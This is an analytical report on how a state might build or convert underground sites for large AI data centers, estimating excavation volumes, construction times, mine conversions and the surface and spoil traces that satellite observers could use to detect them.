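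The Chinese technology company Tencent has built a much larger site at Gui'an in Guizhou province. Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* puts the tunnelled area at more than 30,000 square metres, made up of new excavation and natural caves. Its five entrances are all on one side of a 100-metre-high hill, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*. Each entrance is about 15 metres high and has two floors, so each storey is about 7 metres high, which is between the low and central assumptions.

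If the 30,000 square metres include both floors, the tunnels have a volume of about 210,000 cubic metres. If that area is only the tunnels' footprint, the volume is twice that. Some of this space was already caves, but no published account gives the amount.

They also don't give the power of the equipment in the tunnels. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that the whole center can hold 300,000 servers, a sixth of them in the tunnels. If an ordinary server draws about 400 watts, those 50,000 servers need 20 MW, and the tunnels provide 10,000 to 21,000 cubic metres per MW. The same floors could hold about 100 MW of AI equipment at 300 square metres per MW. Vertiv, which supplied some of the equipment, mentions more data center buildings outside, so Tencent did not have to fit everything into the hill.

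The Hong Kong government has also considered putting data centers in caverns, but its 2011 study doesn't give an area or power capacity for one. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Hong Kong* lists a planned above-ground site at Sandy Ridge with 250,000 square metres of floor and an IT load of 240 MW. That is 1,040 square metres per MW, well above the high case. Blackridge is a market-research company and does not explain what the area includes. Still, the figure suggests that commercial developers can use much more space per megawatt than a supplier's model plan shows.

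All the underground designs need about 10,000 cubic metres per MW or more, which is near the top of the range. However, they use ordinary servers, and a state excavating a mountain for a training cluster would have no reason to install 7 kW racks. The designs are better evidence for the assumed heights than for the total volume. The floor area still depends on Schneider Electric's plans for surface buildings.

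### Many tunnels or a few large caverns

A builder can provide the same floor area in many narrow tunnels or in a few large caverns. The table compares three layouts for the 150 MW site, each with 45,000 square metres of floor. It assumes pillars as wide as the halls, a connecting tunnel along each end of the group, and two 300-metre entrance tunnels. The connecting and entrance tunnels each have a cross-section of 40 square metres.

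| Layout | Number of halls | Total length of halls | Volume of halls | Volume with tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels 8 m wide, one storey | 19 | 5.6 km | 320,000 m³ | 370,000 m³ |
| Halls 15 m wide, one storey | 10 | 3.0 km | 360,000 m³ | 410,000 m³ |
| Caverns 20 m wide, two storeys | 4 | 1.1 km | 260,000 m³ | 300,000 m³ |

The totals are lower than the central estimate of 540,000 cubic metres because they leave out ventilation shafts, pipe galleries and lining. Judging by these totals, an overhead factor of 1.5 also seems high for a site of this size, and using 1.3 would reduce the estimate to about 470,000 cubic metres.

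Narrow tunnels need less rock removed per square metre of floor than the 15-metre halls because their arches are lower, but they use the floor less efficiently. A tunnel 8 metres wide fits two rows of cabinets and three 1.8-metre aisles, whereas neighbouring rows in a wide hall can share an aisle. The extra floor could easily cancel the saving. The main advantage of narrow tunnels is that they can pass through rock too broken to support a wide roof.

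The two-storey caverns produce about a quarter less rock than the 15-metre halls and fit into 4 hectares instead of almost 9, so a small site under a modest hill can have more capacity than you would expect from its width. The two-storey caverns need good rock, because their roofs are wider and their walls are higher.

The number of portals varies much more between layouts than the volume of rock does. If every hall opens directly onto the hillside, as Tencent's tunnels apparently do, the narrow layout has 19 portals and the large caverns have four. If the halls share access tunnels, two portals may be enough for any of these layouts, one for normal traffic and one for escape. Swiss law requires an exit within 75 metres of any point, which is why Eccus limits its tubes to 150 metres. A state could ignore such a rule, but it would still want a second way out for its technicians and a path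 for fresh air. An observer who counts portals can therefore learn more about the layout than about the data center's power capacity.

Dividing the cluster among separate mountains would produce more rock in total but much less at each site. In Scher and Thiergart's example of 20 sites of about 6 MW each, the halls at each site would have a volume of 14,400 cubic metres, using the central values for floor area and height, and a 300-metre access tunnel would add 12,000. Each site would therefore produce about 26,000 cubic metres of rock. The 20 sites together would produce about 530,000 cubic metres, over a fifth more than the 430,000 from a single 120 MW site.

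## Can an existing mine or tunnel replace the digging?

A state that moves its chips into an old mine can avoid most of this excavation. Miners removed the rock years ago, so neither the cavity nor the heaps outside would look suspicious. This is the strongest objection to searching for data centers by their spoil. Reuse is already normal practice for underground data centers, as Miller notes in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (2026). At the central estimate, digging a 150 MW site from solid rock would produce about 54,000 truckloads of spoil, while a conversion might produce none.

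### What four conversions have achieved

Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine beside a fjord in western Norway. It has 120,000 square metres of floor in 75 halls and opened in 2017, two years after it was announced, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center*. When an investment fund bought a majority stake in 2020, only 10 MW of an advertised 200 MW was in operation, as Computer Weekly reported in *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund*. By July 2026 about 40 MW was online and another 40 MW was under construction, according to 3i Group's *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), a filing with the Norwegian competition authority. BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025) reports that 80 MW was already in use, but that is probably the contracted total.

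Iron Mountain, an American records-storage company, runs a data center 67 metres down in a Pennsylvania limestone mine that closed in the 1950s. Iron Mountain's *Western Pennsylvania Data Center* lists the site at 330,000 square feet (about 31,000 square metres) with a capacity of 15.5 MW. That is 2,000 square metres per MW, nearly seven times the central estimate for AI equipment.

Trentino DataMine, a public-private company, built its data center about 100 metres down in a dolomite mine in the Italian Alps. Chapman's *Why a Mine in the Italian Alps is Home to a 5MW Data Centre* describes the mine as fully operational. The provincial government, Provincia autonoma di Trento, says the mine's empty chambers already store apples and sparkling wine. The company still dug new space for its servers. GPI's *La montagna che ha vinto il tempo* (2026), a statement by one of the partners, describes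 two galleries 170 metres long, 12 metres wide and 7 metres high.

The Trentino project removed 63,000 cubic metres of rock, or 12,600 per MW, which is 3.5 times the central estimate for a site dug from scratch. Even if the figure refers to loose rock, the volume in place would be about 8,400 cubic metres per MW. Most of the excess comes from the large floor area of the two galleries, about 800 square metres per MW. The excavation took eight months, according to Rinnovabili, an environmental news site. In April 2026 the Provincia autonoma di Trento announced that the company had completed the center less than two and a half years after being founded.

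The newest of the four projects is in Kobe, Japan. On 6 October 2026 the property company Mitsui Fudosan said it would convert a tunnel in which a conveyor belt carried soil until 2005 into a data center, Mynavi News reports. The company plans to install servers in containers, cool them with groundwater and start service at the end of 2027. The site would eventually draw up to 20 MW, some of which may go to cooling rather than the computers. The section of tunnel is about 3 kilometres long and has 17,000 square metres of floor, according to the tender document for the lease, the City of Kobe's *ベルトコンベア跡トンネル施設貸付 実施要領* (2026). The city expects to hand it over about three months after signing the contract, which leaves roughly a year for the first phase of the conversion.

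| Site | Floor area | Power in place | Power planned | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal | 120,000 m², mostly empty | about 40 MW | 80 MW contracted, 200 MW advertised | 2 years to opening, then about 12 months per customer |
| Iron Mountain | 31,000 m² | 15.5 MW | not stated | not stated |
| Trentino DataMine | 4,100 m² in the two galleries | 5 MW | not stated | under 2.5 years, including 8 months of digging |
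| Kobe | 17,000 m² | none yet | up to 20 MW | about 1 year for the first phase |

Lefdal and Iron Mountain exceed the 10 MW reference site, and Kobe probably will too. None of the four has reached 150 MW of installed load. Lefdal is closest, with about a quarter of that nine years after it opened, and its current contracts would bring it to just over half. Tencent's tunnels at Gui'an are also well short, at roughly 20 MW.

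A state with its own chips could probably fit the middle reference site, at 150 MW, into a mine like Lefdal without digging new halls. At the central estimate, the site would need only three eighths of Lefdal's floor. Most of Lefdal's caverns are still empty, as BeBeez reported in 2026, so a lack of space cannot explain its low power figure. The more likely reason is that the operator fits out halls as customers sign contracts, and a state using its own chips would not have to wait for customers. The operator has also reinforced the last stretch of its grid connection to 200 MW, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*.

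### What makes a cavity unsuitable

Most cavities are much less convenient than Lefdal. The Kobe tunnel is only 4.7 to 5.6 metres wide and 3.3 to 3.8 metres high, according to the City of Kobe's *ベルトコンベヤトンネルの利用について*. That leaves little room above the cabinets for pipes and hot-air ducts. One former machine room is 14 metres wide and 10 metres high but only 80 metres long, which is enough for perhaps 4 MW. If 3 kilometres of tunnel can take 20 MW, 150 MW would need more than 20 kilometres, but the whole conveyor was only 14.5 kilometres long.

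An operator could enlarge a narrow tunnel, but that would produce spoil. Widening the 3 kilometres of tunnel at Kobe from a cross-section of about 15 square metres to 40 would produce 75,000 cubic metres of rock, measured in place. Digging a completely new 10 MW site would produce about half as much.

Mines have more room, but not always in a useful shape. In many limestone and salt mines, the miners left pillars of rock to hold up the roof. If the pillars are square and as wide as the rooms between them, they take up a quarter of the mine's area and divide the rest into a grid of passages. The rows of cabinets have to fit between the pillars, because removing one could bring down the roof. In a very large mine, the lost space hardly matters. Mission Critical Magazine, a trade publication, reports that the Iron Mountain site has 1,000 acres of underground space, while the company describes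 a campus of 315 acres, or 1.3 million square metres. Even the smaller figure, less a quarter for pillars, is three times the floor area that a 1,000 MW site needs.

Even a mine that is big enough can be ruled out by the condition of its rock. The roof may have loosened since the miners left, and it has to stay safe for years above very expensive equipment. Checking and securing it takes time, though it produces little rock. Deep workings also tend to flood once the pumps stop. Chapman reports that Giuliano Claudio Peritore, who heads Italy's association of internet providers, told Euronews he had thought mines were too humid for a data center. He called the dolomite at Trentino "absolutely dry" and regarded the site as a special case.

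Water can also help, because it carries heat away. Iron Mountain cools its servers with an underground lake, which the company puts at 100 acres. Better Buildings Solution Center's *Iron Mountain Data Centers*, a page from a US Department of Energy programme, gives 35 acres. If the lake covers 100 acres, is 10 metres deep and loses no heat, 15.5 MW would warm it by one degree Celsius in about two weeks. The surrounding rock and fresh groundwater may well absorb that much heat, but 1,000 MW would warm the lake by a degree every five hours. A site of that size needs a river, the sea or a large cooling plant on the surface, however much floor space the mine has. Lefdal can use water from a fjord 500 metres deep for cooling.

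Power supply further limits which mines and tunnels are suitable. Even Lefdal had only 20 MW available until April 2023, when a connection to the regional 132-kilovolt network raised this to 80 MW. In Kobe, the city leaves the tenant to arrange both electricity and water.

Cavities that pass all these tests for a 150 MW data center are probably rare, while those that could hold a 10 MW one are much more common. Helsinki's underground premises average about 24,000 cubic metres each, enough for less than 7 MW at the central estimate.

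### What a conversion leaves to see

Using an existing mine or tunnel eliminates the largest source of traffic, the trucks that carry away rock. A 150 MW cluster of GB300 racks needs about 1,900 cabinets, including those for networking, which would take about 160 truckloads at a dozen cabinets each. Cooling units, transformers, batteries and building materials would add many more. Trentino DataMine, with just 5 MW, laid 3 kilometres of pipe and 54 kilometres of cable in its first phase alone. Even if everything else took twenty times as many trucks as the cabinets, the total would be about 3,400, or 6% of the trips needed to remove the spoil from a new site. Spread over a year, that is about nine trucks a day. Few people would notice them at a working mine, but they would stand out at one closed for decades.

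The trucks and their loads also have to fit through the entrance. Lefdal's chief commercial officer, Mats Andersson, told Data Center Dynamics that within three to four years he expects AI equipment to arrive in single 16-tonne units 6 metres long, 3 metres wide and 3 metres high. The company is already preparing wider doors and stronger floors in its data halls. A mine built for small wagons would need a larger portal and a better road, and both would show in satellite images as fresh concrete, a cut slope or a widened track. Modern mines often have ramps for heavy trucks, so their entrances may need no change.

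Part of a converted site usually stays on the surface. At Trentino, about a fifth of the total area is above ground, according to Rinnovabili. Iron Mountain has a welcome center, a vehicle inspection station and 120 parking spaces, most of which a secret site could do without. Lefdal put even its transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones, and BeBeez describes its exterior as blending into the rock face. A site like this still needs a power line to the hillside and some way to get rid of its heat.

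Each of these signs can have other causes. Companies also turn old mines into archives and cold stores, and mines reopen when metal prices rise. An archive draws very little power, and a reopened mine ships ore, so a closed mine that gets a connection for 100 MW or more and ships nothing out is hard to explain as either. At an active mine, the operator can attribute both the power and the trucks to mining.

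### Are there few enough mines to watch?

Many of the mines and tunnels that could be reused are known beforehand, whereas new excavation could start in any suitable hill. Some governments keep registers of mines, and the United States, for example, has a national repository of maps of closed ones. Where the records include production, an observer can estimate the size of the cavity from the tonnage. A cubic metre of solid limestone weighs about 2.6 tonnes, so the central estimate of 540,000 cubic metres for a 150 MW site corresponds to 1.4 million tonnes of rock, and the low estimate to 300,000 tonnes. A mine that yielded less than 300,000 tonnes is too small for such a site unless someone enlarges it.

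Analysts can then remove open pits, flooded workings and cavities that the owners have filled. Kobe, for example, has already filled or otherwise closed the southern part of its conveyor route. Analysts can also give lower priority to mines without a large source of cooling water or a high-voltage line nearby. In most countries, the remaining list for 150 MW should be short enough for a few analysts to check regularly, although this is a judgement rather than a count. The filter is much weaker at 10 MW, because the central estimate is only 94,000 tonnes of rock, which even a small mine can produce. A list of every such mine in a large country would probably be too long to check by hand.

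The greater weakness is that the government hiding the data center may also keep the register. That government can leave out a mine and is very unlikely to list its secret military tunnels, some of which may be in better condition than any mine. An outside observer would have to supplement the register with old geological surveys, mining companies' reports and satellite images from when the mine was working. Military tunnels that predate good imagery may not appear in any of these sources.

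Legitimate conversions will also make the list harder to use if they become common. Mitsui Fudosan describes the Kobe project as a first step and hopes to convert disused tunnels and mines across Japan. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring parties to declare every large underground cavity and any change in how it is used. Inspectors could then visit declared mines, and an undeclared conversion would be a violation regardless of what the operator had put inside.

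The list is most useful if monitoring starts before the conversion does. At Lefdal, about 12 months pass between a customer's contract and the installation of its equipment, and Kobe's timetable is similar, so an image every month or two should catch the deliveries and any work at the entrance. If the state finished the conversion before the agreement took effect, observers searching archived images would have no fresh spoil heap to help them identify the mine.

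## How long does the excavation take, and what equipment does it need?

For a state without a suitable mine, digging the space for a 150 MW data center would probably take two to three years, and installing the equipment would bring the total to three or four. A 10 MW site would take about a year and a half in all. A 1,000 MW site would take six or seven years, unless the builder used nearly as many tunnelling crews as a country like Norway employs.

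### One round of drill and blast

Builders usually excavate caverns and short tunnels in hard rock by drill and blast, which lengthens the tunnel by a few metres at a time. Each cycle, or round, begins with a rig with two or more drilling arms boring a pattern of holes into the face, the wall of rock at the end of the tunnel. For a small tunnel with a cross-section of 19.5 square metres, the pattern might have 40 holes, each 3.2 metres deep.

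The crew loads the holes with explosives, withdraws and fires them in a set order, with short delays. The holes in the middle go off first and open a cavity for the surrounding rock to break into. The holes along the walls and roof go off later, with lighter charges that do less damage to the rock behind them. The blast lengthens the tunnel by about 3 metres and leaves nearly 60 cubic metres of rock, measured before blasting, on the floor.

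Fans clear the fumes before anyone returns. Loaders and trucks then remove the broken rock, and the crew knocks loose pieces off the roof, sprays on concrete and installs steel bolts. Once the crew has extended the air duct, cables and pipes, the rig drives back to the face.

How often a crew can repeat this depends on the rock and the size of the tunnel. *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern for the Hyper-Kamiokande* (Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) reports that each round advanced the tunnels by 3 to 4 metres during work on a neutrino detector 600 metres under a Japanese mountain. In the main cavern, the contractor ran two shifts and blasted at the change of shift, so nobody had to stop work while the fumes cleared. *Comparison of two different tunnelling methods in hard rock*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, estimates that a water tunnel would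 advance 39 metres a week by drill and blast, and 65 metres by boring machine. With 3-metre rounds, 39 metres is 13 rounds a week, or just under two a day. Poor rock requires shorter rounds and more support, which can easily halve this rate.

Blasting at fixed hours also produces a regular pattern that a nearby seismometer could pick up, although quarries keep to schedules too.

### Digging a hall from the top down

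A large hall is too high to blast in one piece. The crew starts with a tunnel just under the future roof, widens it to the full span, and secures the roof with bolts and sprayed concrete while it is still within easy reach. The crew then removes the rock below in layers called benches. A hall 15 metres wide with 6-metre walls is 9 metres high in the middle, so it needs a top layer of 5 or 6 metres and one bench. The two-storey caverns, about 13 metres high, would need two or more benches.

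Excavating a cavern's roof is slower than excavating the space below it. At Hyper-Kamiokande, the builders dug a spiral tunnel to the highest point of the dome and enlarged it in six rings, stopping repeatedly to install long steel anchors. They then excavated the cylinder below in 19 benches. The rock fell through a central shaft 3.4 metres wide to trucks at the bottom, as the Institute for Cosmic Ray Research explains. Work on the dome began in November 2022, according to Asaoka and colleagues, and work on the cylinder began in October 2023, according to Science Japan. Based on these dates and the cavern's dimensions, the builders removed about 145 cubic metres of rock a day from the dome and about 410 from the cylinder.

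A data center's roof would be much easier to secure than a dome 69 metres wide, so the difference should be smaller. But a builder in a hurry still gains more from extra height than from extra width, which is another reason to expect two-storey caverns where the rock allows them.

### Tunnel boring machines

A tunnel boring machine presses a rotating cutting head against the rock face and carries the broken rock away behind it, without stopping to blast. It is about two thirds faster than drill and blast, according to the Chalmers estimates. However, it cuts a round hole of one diameter, and the shielded types need a curve radius of at least about 150 metres.

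This makes the machine a poor fit for a group of short parallel halls. In the narrowest layout for the 150 MW site, only 8 metres of rock separate the 19 tunnels. The machine could not turn from one into the next, so the crew would have to pull it back or take it apart 18 times. Even if that took no time, 5.6 kilometres of tunnel at 65 metres a week would take 20 months. A single tube of that length would suit the machine better, but it would spread the racks over several kilometres, too far for many of the optical links.

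The builder also has to wait for the boring machine, which typically takes 9 to 12 months from order to delivery if new and 3 to 6 months if refurbished. Assembly on site takes another 3 to 6 weeks, and the machine then runs at about half speed for a month or two while the crew installs the rest of its equipment. The order could reveal the project, because few companies build such machines. A boring machine makes most sense for an access tunnel several kilometres long, which a state might build to keep the portal far from the halls.

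### Calculating the excavation time

The time needed to excavate a site is roughly

*excavation time = volume in place ÷ (number of working faces × daily output per face)*

A reasonable estimate is that each face yields 200 cubic metres of rock a day, measured in place and averaged over every day of the year. An access tunnel with a cross-section of 40 square metres yields 220 cubic metres a day if it advances 39 metres a week. In a 15-metre hall, the top layer has a cross-section of about 70 square metres, so one 3-metre round a day yields 210 cubic metres. Good rock and experienced crews might double the average, while bad rock could halve it.

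| Site and central volume | One face | Four faces | Ten faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW, 36,000 m³ | 6 months | 6 weeks | 18 days |
| 150 MW, 540,000 m³ | 7.4 years | 22 months | 9 months |
| 1,000 MW, 3.6 million m³ | 49 years | 12 years | 5 years |

The volume to be excavated is at least as uncertain as the output. Excavating the 150 MW site from four faces would take 5 months at the low estimate of volume and 6 years at the high one.

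The shortest times in the table are unrealistic, because a crew can't start on a hall until a tunnel reaches it. A 200-metre access tunnel takes about five weeks. The 10 MW site has only 3,000 square metres of floor, enough for two halls of 100 metres, so it has no room for ten faces. Excavating it from two faces would take about four months, including the access tunnel. The two galleries at Trentino DataMine together yielded at most 260 cubic metres a day, somewhat less than the formula predicts.

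The 1,000 MW site, by contrast, has plenty of faces in its 67 halls, but each face needs a crew and access to machines. Working 40 faces at once would finish the excavation in 15 months and remove 2.9 million cubic metres a year. All of Norway excavates about 4 million cubic metres in an average year, not counting mines, and excavated just over 7 million in its record year, 2016, according to the Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *The Principles of Norwegian Tunnelling* (2017). Few countries could put that much of their tunnelling capacity into one secret project without delaying road and railway construction.

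### More portals, more hillside

One portal can serve several faces, because the access tunnel can branch inside the mountain. Working on several faces also keeps the machines busier, since the rig can drill at one while the loader clears another. But all the trucks and fresh air have to pass through the same tunnel. Four faces would produce about 80 truckloads a day, and ten would produce about 200, or one every seven minutes around the clock.

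Additional portals relieve this bottleneck and let the builder start several halls at once. But each new portal starts slowly, because the rock near the surface is often weathered and has little weight above it to hold it together. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society (2020) describes first checking the slope above for rocks that could fall, then splitting the first round into three parts, none longer than three metres.

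Each portal also needs a cut in the slope and a level yard in front of it. If a yard covers half a hectare, two portals need one hectare and ten need five. Ten halls that all open onto the hillside would leave a row of cuts nearly 300 metres long. The builder can close the surplus portals afterwards, but the cut slopes and levelled ground are hard to disguise. A state can therefore shorten the work from several years to one by using more portals, but the site will be wider.

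### Four caverns as a check

Builders excavated all four caverns in the table by drill and blast. The daily averages cover the whole excavation and combine the output of all the faces in use.

| Project | Volume in place | Start and finish of excavation | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE caverns, South Dakota | about 270,000 m³ | 2021 to February 2024, with about 2 years of blasting | 370 m³ while blasting |
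| Hyper-Kamiokande, Japan | 479,000 m³ | May 2021 to July 2025 | 310 m³ |
| Gjøvik hall, Norway | 140,000 m³ | 9 months between 1991 and 1993 | 510 m³ |
| Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado | 170,000 to 240,000 m³ | June 1961 to May 1964 | 160 to 230 m³ |

DUNE is an American neutrino experiment about 1.5 kilometres underground. Fermilab, which runs it, says that workers spent almost two years blasting and removing close to 800,000 tons of rock, which would be about 270,000 cubic metres before it was broken up. They first had to take their heavy machines apart, lower them down an existing shaft and reassemble them. They also bored a 400-metre ventilation shaft before the main excavation, according to the Sanford Underground Research Facility, which hosts the experiment. Banks (2024), in *Excavation of huge caverns complete for the US Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment*, reported the end of the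 excavation on 2 February 2024.

At Hyper-Kamiokande, reaching the cavern took much of the excavation time. The crew started the access tunnel in May 2021 and reached the centre of the future dome by June 2022, according to Osaka City University, but did not start excavating the dome until November. Extra reinforcement of the cavern walls later delayed completion by about six months.

These two projects also support the earlier estimate for tunnels and shafts. Hyper-Kamiokande's main cavern is 321,000 cubic metres, so the overhead factor is 1.5. The three DUNE caverns total about 192,000 cubic metres, which gives a factor of 1.4.

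Gjøvik was the fastest. The engineering firm Multiconsult reports that blasting and support took nine months, and the Norwegian Tunnelling Society adds that the crew opened the full span in about 100 days. The hall lies only 25 to 55 metres below the surface, beside a swimming pool the town had already built in the same rock, so the engineers already knew the geology well when they started.

Cheyenne Mountain, the American command center for air defence, most resembles a secret military site of the four, although it was built openly. The two volumes in the table come from different sources. The Colorado Springs Pioneers Museum's *NORAD* says the first phase removed more than 6 million cubic feet (170,000 cubic metres) of granite. SAH Archipedia, an encyclopedia of American architecture, gives a total of 693,000 tons, or nearly 240,000 cubic metres.

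Excavation at Cheyenne Mountain started quickly, but the last part took longer than all the rest. The excavation was 53% complete by 20 December 1961, six months after the ceremonial first blast, according to the encyclopedia article *Construction of the Cheyenne Mountain Complex*. It was almost finished in August 1962, but a geological fault in the roof of one intersection then required a massive concrete dome. Additions to the contract extended the work by another year, according to the contractor's archive at Weber State University.

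None of the four projects averaged more than 510 cubic metres a day, about the rate the formula gives for two or three faces. At that speed the 150 MW site would take almost three years to excavate, and at Hyper-Kamiokande's speed nearly five. A data center might go somewhat faster, because its many separate halls give crews more places to work than one giant cavern does. Still, these rates are a good reason to doubt that a builder could finish the site in the nine months that the table gives for ten faces.

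### From bare rock to a working data center

The excavation times already include most of the roof support, because crews install it as they dig. At Gjøvik, even a 61-metre span needed only bolts at 2.5-metre intervals, some longer cable anchors and 10 centimetres of sprayed concrete. A full concrete lining would take longer. The builder also has to lay drains and a floor, and put up screens against dripping water. In good rock, this work should add a few months at most, and crews can do much of it in one hall while others blast the next.

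Installing the equipment takes longer. At Gjøvik, work other than excavation took up well over a year of the two-year project. The air force command center at Cheyenne Mountain went into operation in April 1966, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, almost two years after the excavation ended. Hyper-Kamiokande should start operating in 2028, according to the University of Tokyo's *Excavation of the Colossal Cavern for Hyper-Kamiokande Completed* (2025), but installing 20,000 light sensors in a giant water tank is a poor guide to installing server racks. The Lefdal and Kobe conversions are better guides, and both suggest about a year.

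Adding a year to the excavation time gives about 16 months for the 10 MW site, or a year and a half with an allowance for preparing the portal. The 150 MW site would take about three years with four faces, or four years at Gjøvik's pace. At 1,000 MW, excavating the rock alone would take five years with ten faces. A builder could save time by installing racks in the first halls while excavation continues, but would have to protect the equipment from dust and blast shock.

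Published estimates for purpose-built underground data centers are scarce. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, quotes Larry Hall, owner of the American bunker company Survival Condo, who expects an underground facility to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for a surface site. His estimate agrees with the calculation for 150 MW, but this may be a coincidence, because Hall is describing hardened concrete bunkers and Jones doesn't give their power capacity.

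Hall also has a commercial interest in the answer, because a long construction time makes existing bunkers more attractive to his clients. He puts the cost of a new bunker at more than $2,000 per square foot, whereas his company has priced an existing one at $45 million for 54,000 square feet, or about $830 per square foot.

### What the work puts on the surface

Excavation needs a small industrial site outside the portal. The table gives rough sizes, since contractors choose their equipment to suit the job, and compares them with three image resolutions (the width of ground that one pixel covers). Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres, and commercial operators sell images at 3 metres and 0.5 metres.

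| Item | Approximate size | At 10 m | At 3 m | At 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal yard | 50 × 100 m | Clear change in the ground | Outline | Full detail |
| Housing for 200 workers | 50 × 100 m | New patch | Rows of buildings | Single cabins |
| Concrete plant | 20 × 40 m | A few pixels | Block of structures | Silos and gravel bins |
| Water treatment ponds or tanks | 10 × 30 m | Barely visible | Visible | Recognisable |
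| Explosives store | Small sheds in a 30 × 30 m clearing | Clearing at most | Clearing | Sheds, earth bank and fence |
| Drill rig | 15 × 3 m | Not visible | Faint mark | Recognisable |
| Loader | 10 × 3 m | Not visible | Faint mark | Recognisable |
| Ventilation fan and duct | 2 m wide, 20 to 30 m long | Not visible | Faint line at best | Visible |

At 10-metre resolution, an analyst can see that someone has cleared and levelled the ground, but not why. Images at 3 metres show the layout of the site, which is often enough to tell a construction camp from a farm. Only the 0.5-metre images show the equipment that points to tunnelling.

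The ventilation duct and the explosives store are more useful signs than the drill rigs, which spend most of their time underground, where a single image can easily miss them. The duct is smaller than a rig, but it runs from a fan in the open air into the portal and has to stay there as long as the crew is blasting. The explosives store is distinctive because it stands apart from the other buildings for safety. The Whole Building Design Guide, an American collection of building standards, publishes a model specification for drill-and-blast contracts that has separate entries for explosives magazines and for the person who looks after them. A site with a boring machine needs such a store only if it also does some blasting.

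The size of the camp depends on the workforce. At Cheyenne Mountain, 200 workers went on strike in December 1961. Housing 200 people at 15 to 20 square metres each takes 3,000 to 4,000 square metres of floor, plus space for paths and parking. A state could house its workers in a nearby town and order concrete from an existing plant, which would remove two of the largest items in the table. Buses and mixer trucks would then have to come and go every day, and the yard, the fan and the water treatment would remain at the portal.

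Most of this equipment leaves when the digging ends, so its arrival and departure in archived images show how long the work lasted. An observer can use that duration to estimate the excavated volume and the size of data center it could hold. If a fan stood outside a portal for 18 months, a crew working at the average rates of the four caverns would have removed between 90,000 and 280,000 cubic metres, enough for a data center of about 25 to 80 MW at the central estimate. The range is wide because the images don't show how many faces were in use underground.

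## Where does the excavated rock go, and what does it leave to see?

Most of the rock from a buried data center would probably stay within a few kilometres of the portal, because moving it farther takes many more trucks. The rock from a 150 MW site, heaped 10 metres deep, would cover about 8 hectares, or eleven football pitches. Builders of large tunnels have filled old pits with rock, tipped it into lakes and turned it into gravel, which can remove the heap but leaves other traces.

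### How much the rock swells

How much excavated material swells depends on how it breaks. Strong rock breaks into hard blocks with large gaps between them, while lumps of clay deform and close some of the gaps. *Bulking of soils & rocks classification descriptions* (Entwisle, Lee and Lawley, 2015) collects published bulking factors for the British Geological Survey. The table shows the range of these factors and the loose volume each would give for the 150 MW site's 540,000 cubic metres, measured before excavation.

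| Material | Bulking factor | Loose volume at 150 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.5 to 1.9 | 810,000 to 1.0 million m³ |
| Gneiss | 1.7 to 1.8 | 900,000 to 970,000 m³ |
| Limestone | 1.6 to 1.8 | 880,000 to 970,000 m³ |
| Sandstone | 1.4 to 1.8 | 750,000 to 970,000 m³ |
| Shale | 1.5 | 810,000 m³ |
| Chalk | 1.3 to 1.5 | 700,000 to 810,000 m³ |
| Clay | 1.2 to 1.4 | 650,000 to 760,000 m³ |

By these figures, a factor of about 1.7 would be more typical than 1.5 for the hard rock in which a builder would prefer to dig wide halls. That factor is for rock that has just landed in a truck. Rock in a heap packs down as bulldozers drive over each layer, the upper layers press on the lower ones, and rain washes fine grains into the gaps. Loadscan, which sells equipment for measuring truckloads, gives a factor of 1.5 for loose blasted rock and 1.3 after compaction.

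The Gotthard Base Tunnel, a 57-kilometre railway tunnel under the Swiss Alps, offers a rough check on how much rock expands when excavated. The trade magazine Tunnels and Tunnelling puts its spoil at 13.3 million cubic metres, or about 25 million tonnes. If the rock weighed 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre in place, it expanded by a factor of about 1.4. A later fact sheet from the Swiss Federal Administration gives 28.2 million tonnes, which would lower the factor to 1.3. A factor of 1.5 is therefore a reasonable compromise, though slightly low for estimating the number of truckloads and slightly high for estimating the volume of an old heap.

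| | 10 MW | 150 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume in place | 36,000 m³ | 540,000 m³ | 3.6 million m³ |
| Loose rock | 54,000 m³ | 810,000 m³ | 5.4 million m³ |
| Weight | 97,000 t | 1.5 million t | 9.7 million t |
| Truckloads of 15 m³ | 3,600 | 54,000 | 360,000 |
| Loads per day over 600 working days | 6 | 90 | 600 |
| Ground covered 10 m deep | 0.5 ha | 8 ha | 54 ha |

The number of loads per day depends on how fast the crews dig. They could finish a 10 MW site in about four months, which would mean 30 loads a day instead of 6. At 1,000 MW, ten working faces would produce about 200 loads a day instead of 600.

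The areas assume vertical sides. The sloping sides of real heaps add about 10% to the footprint at 150 MW and 40% at 10 MW. The depth of 10 metres is realistic for a large project. The plan for Snowy 2.0, a hydropower scheme under construction in Australia, was to place about 7 million cubic metres of spoil on 55 hectares, according to SBS's *Traditional owners concerned with plan to dump spoil in Kosciuszko National Park* (2021). That is an average depth of almost 13 metres.

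### Heaps and filled valleys

Snowy 2.0 will link two reservoirs through an underground power station and about 27 kilometres of tunnels, with another 20 kilometres for access and other purposes. Snowy Hydro's *Spoil Report* (2025) records 754,416 cubic metres of loose spoil in the six months to January 2025, almost as much as the 150 MW site would produce in total. Only 5,442 cubic metres, less than 1%, left the project, and most of that was filter cake and sludge. Ravine Bay alone received about 466,000 cubic metres.

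A heap like this is easy to see while it grows, because freshly broken rock is usually paler than the weathered ground around it and the edge of the heap moves outward from one image to the next. Snowy 2.0 also has ponds to collect the water that drains from its spoil, partly because explosives leave nitrates in blasted rock. An observer with access to the river downstream could test for nitrates, although farm fertiliser also adds them to rivers.

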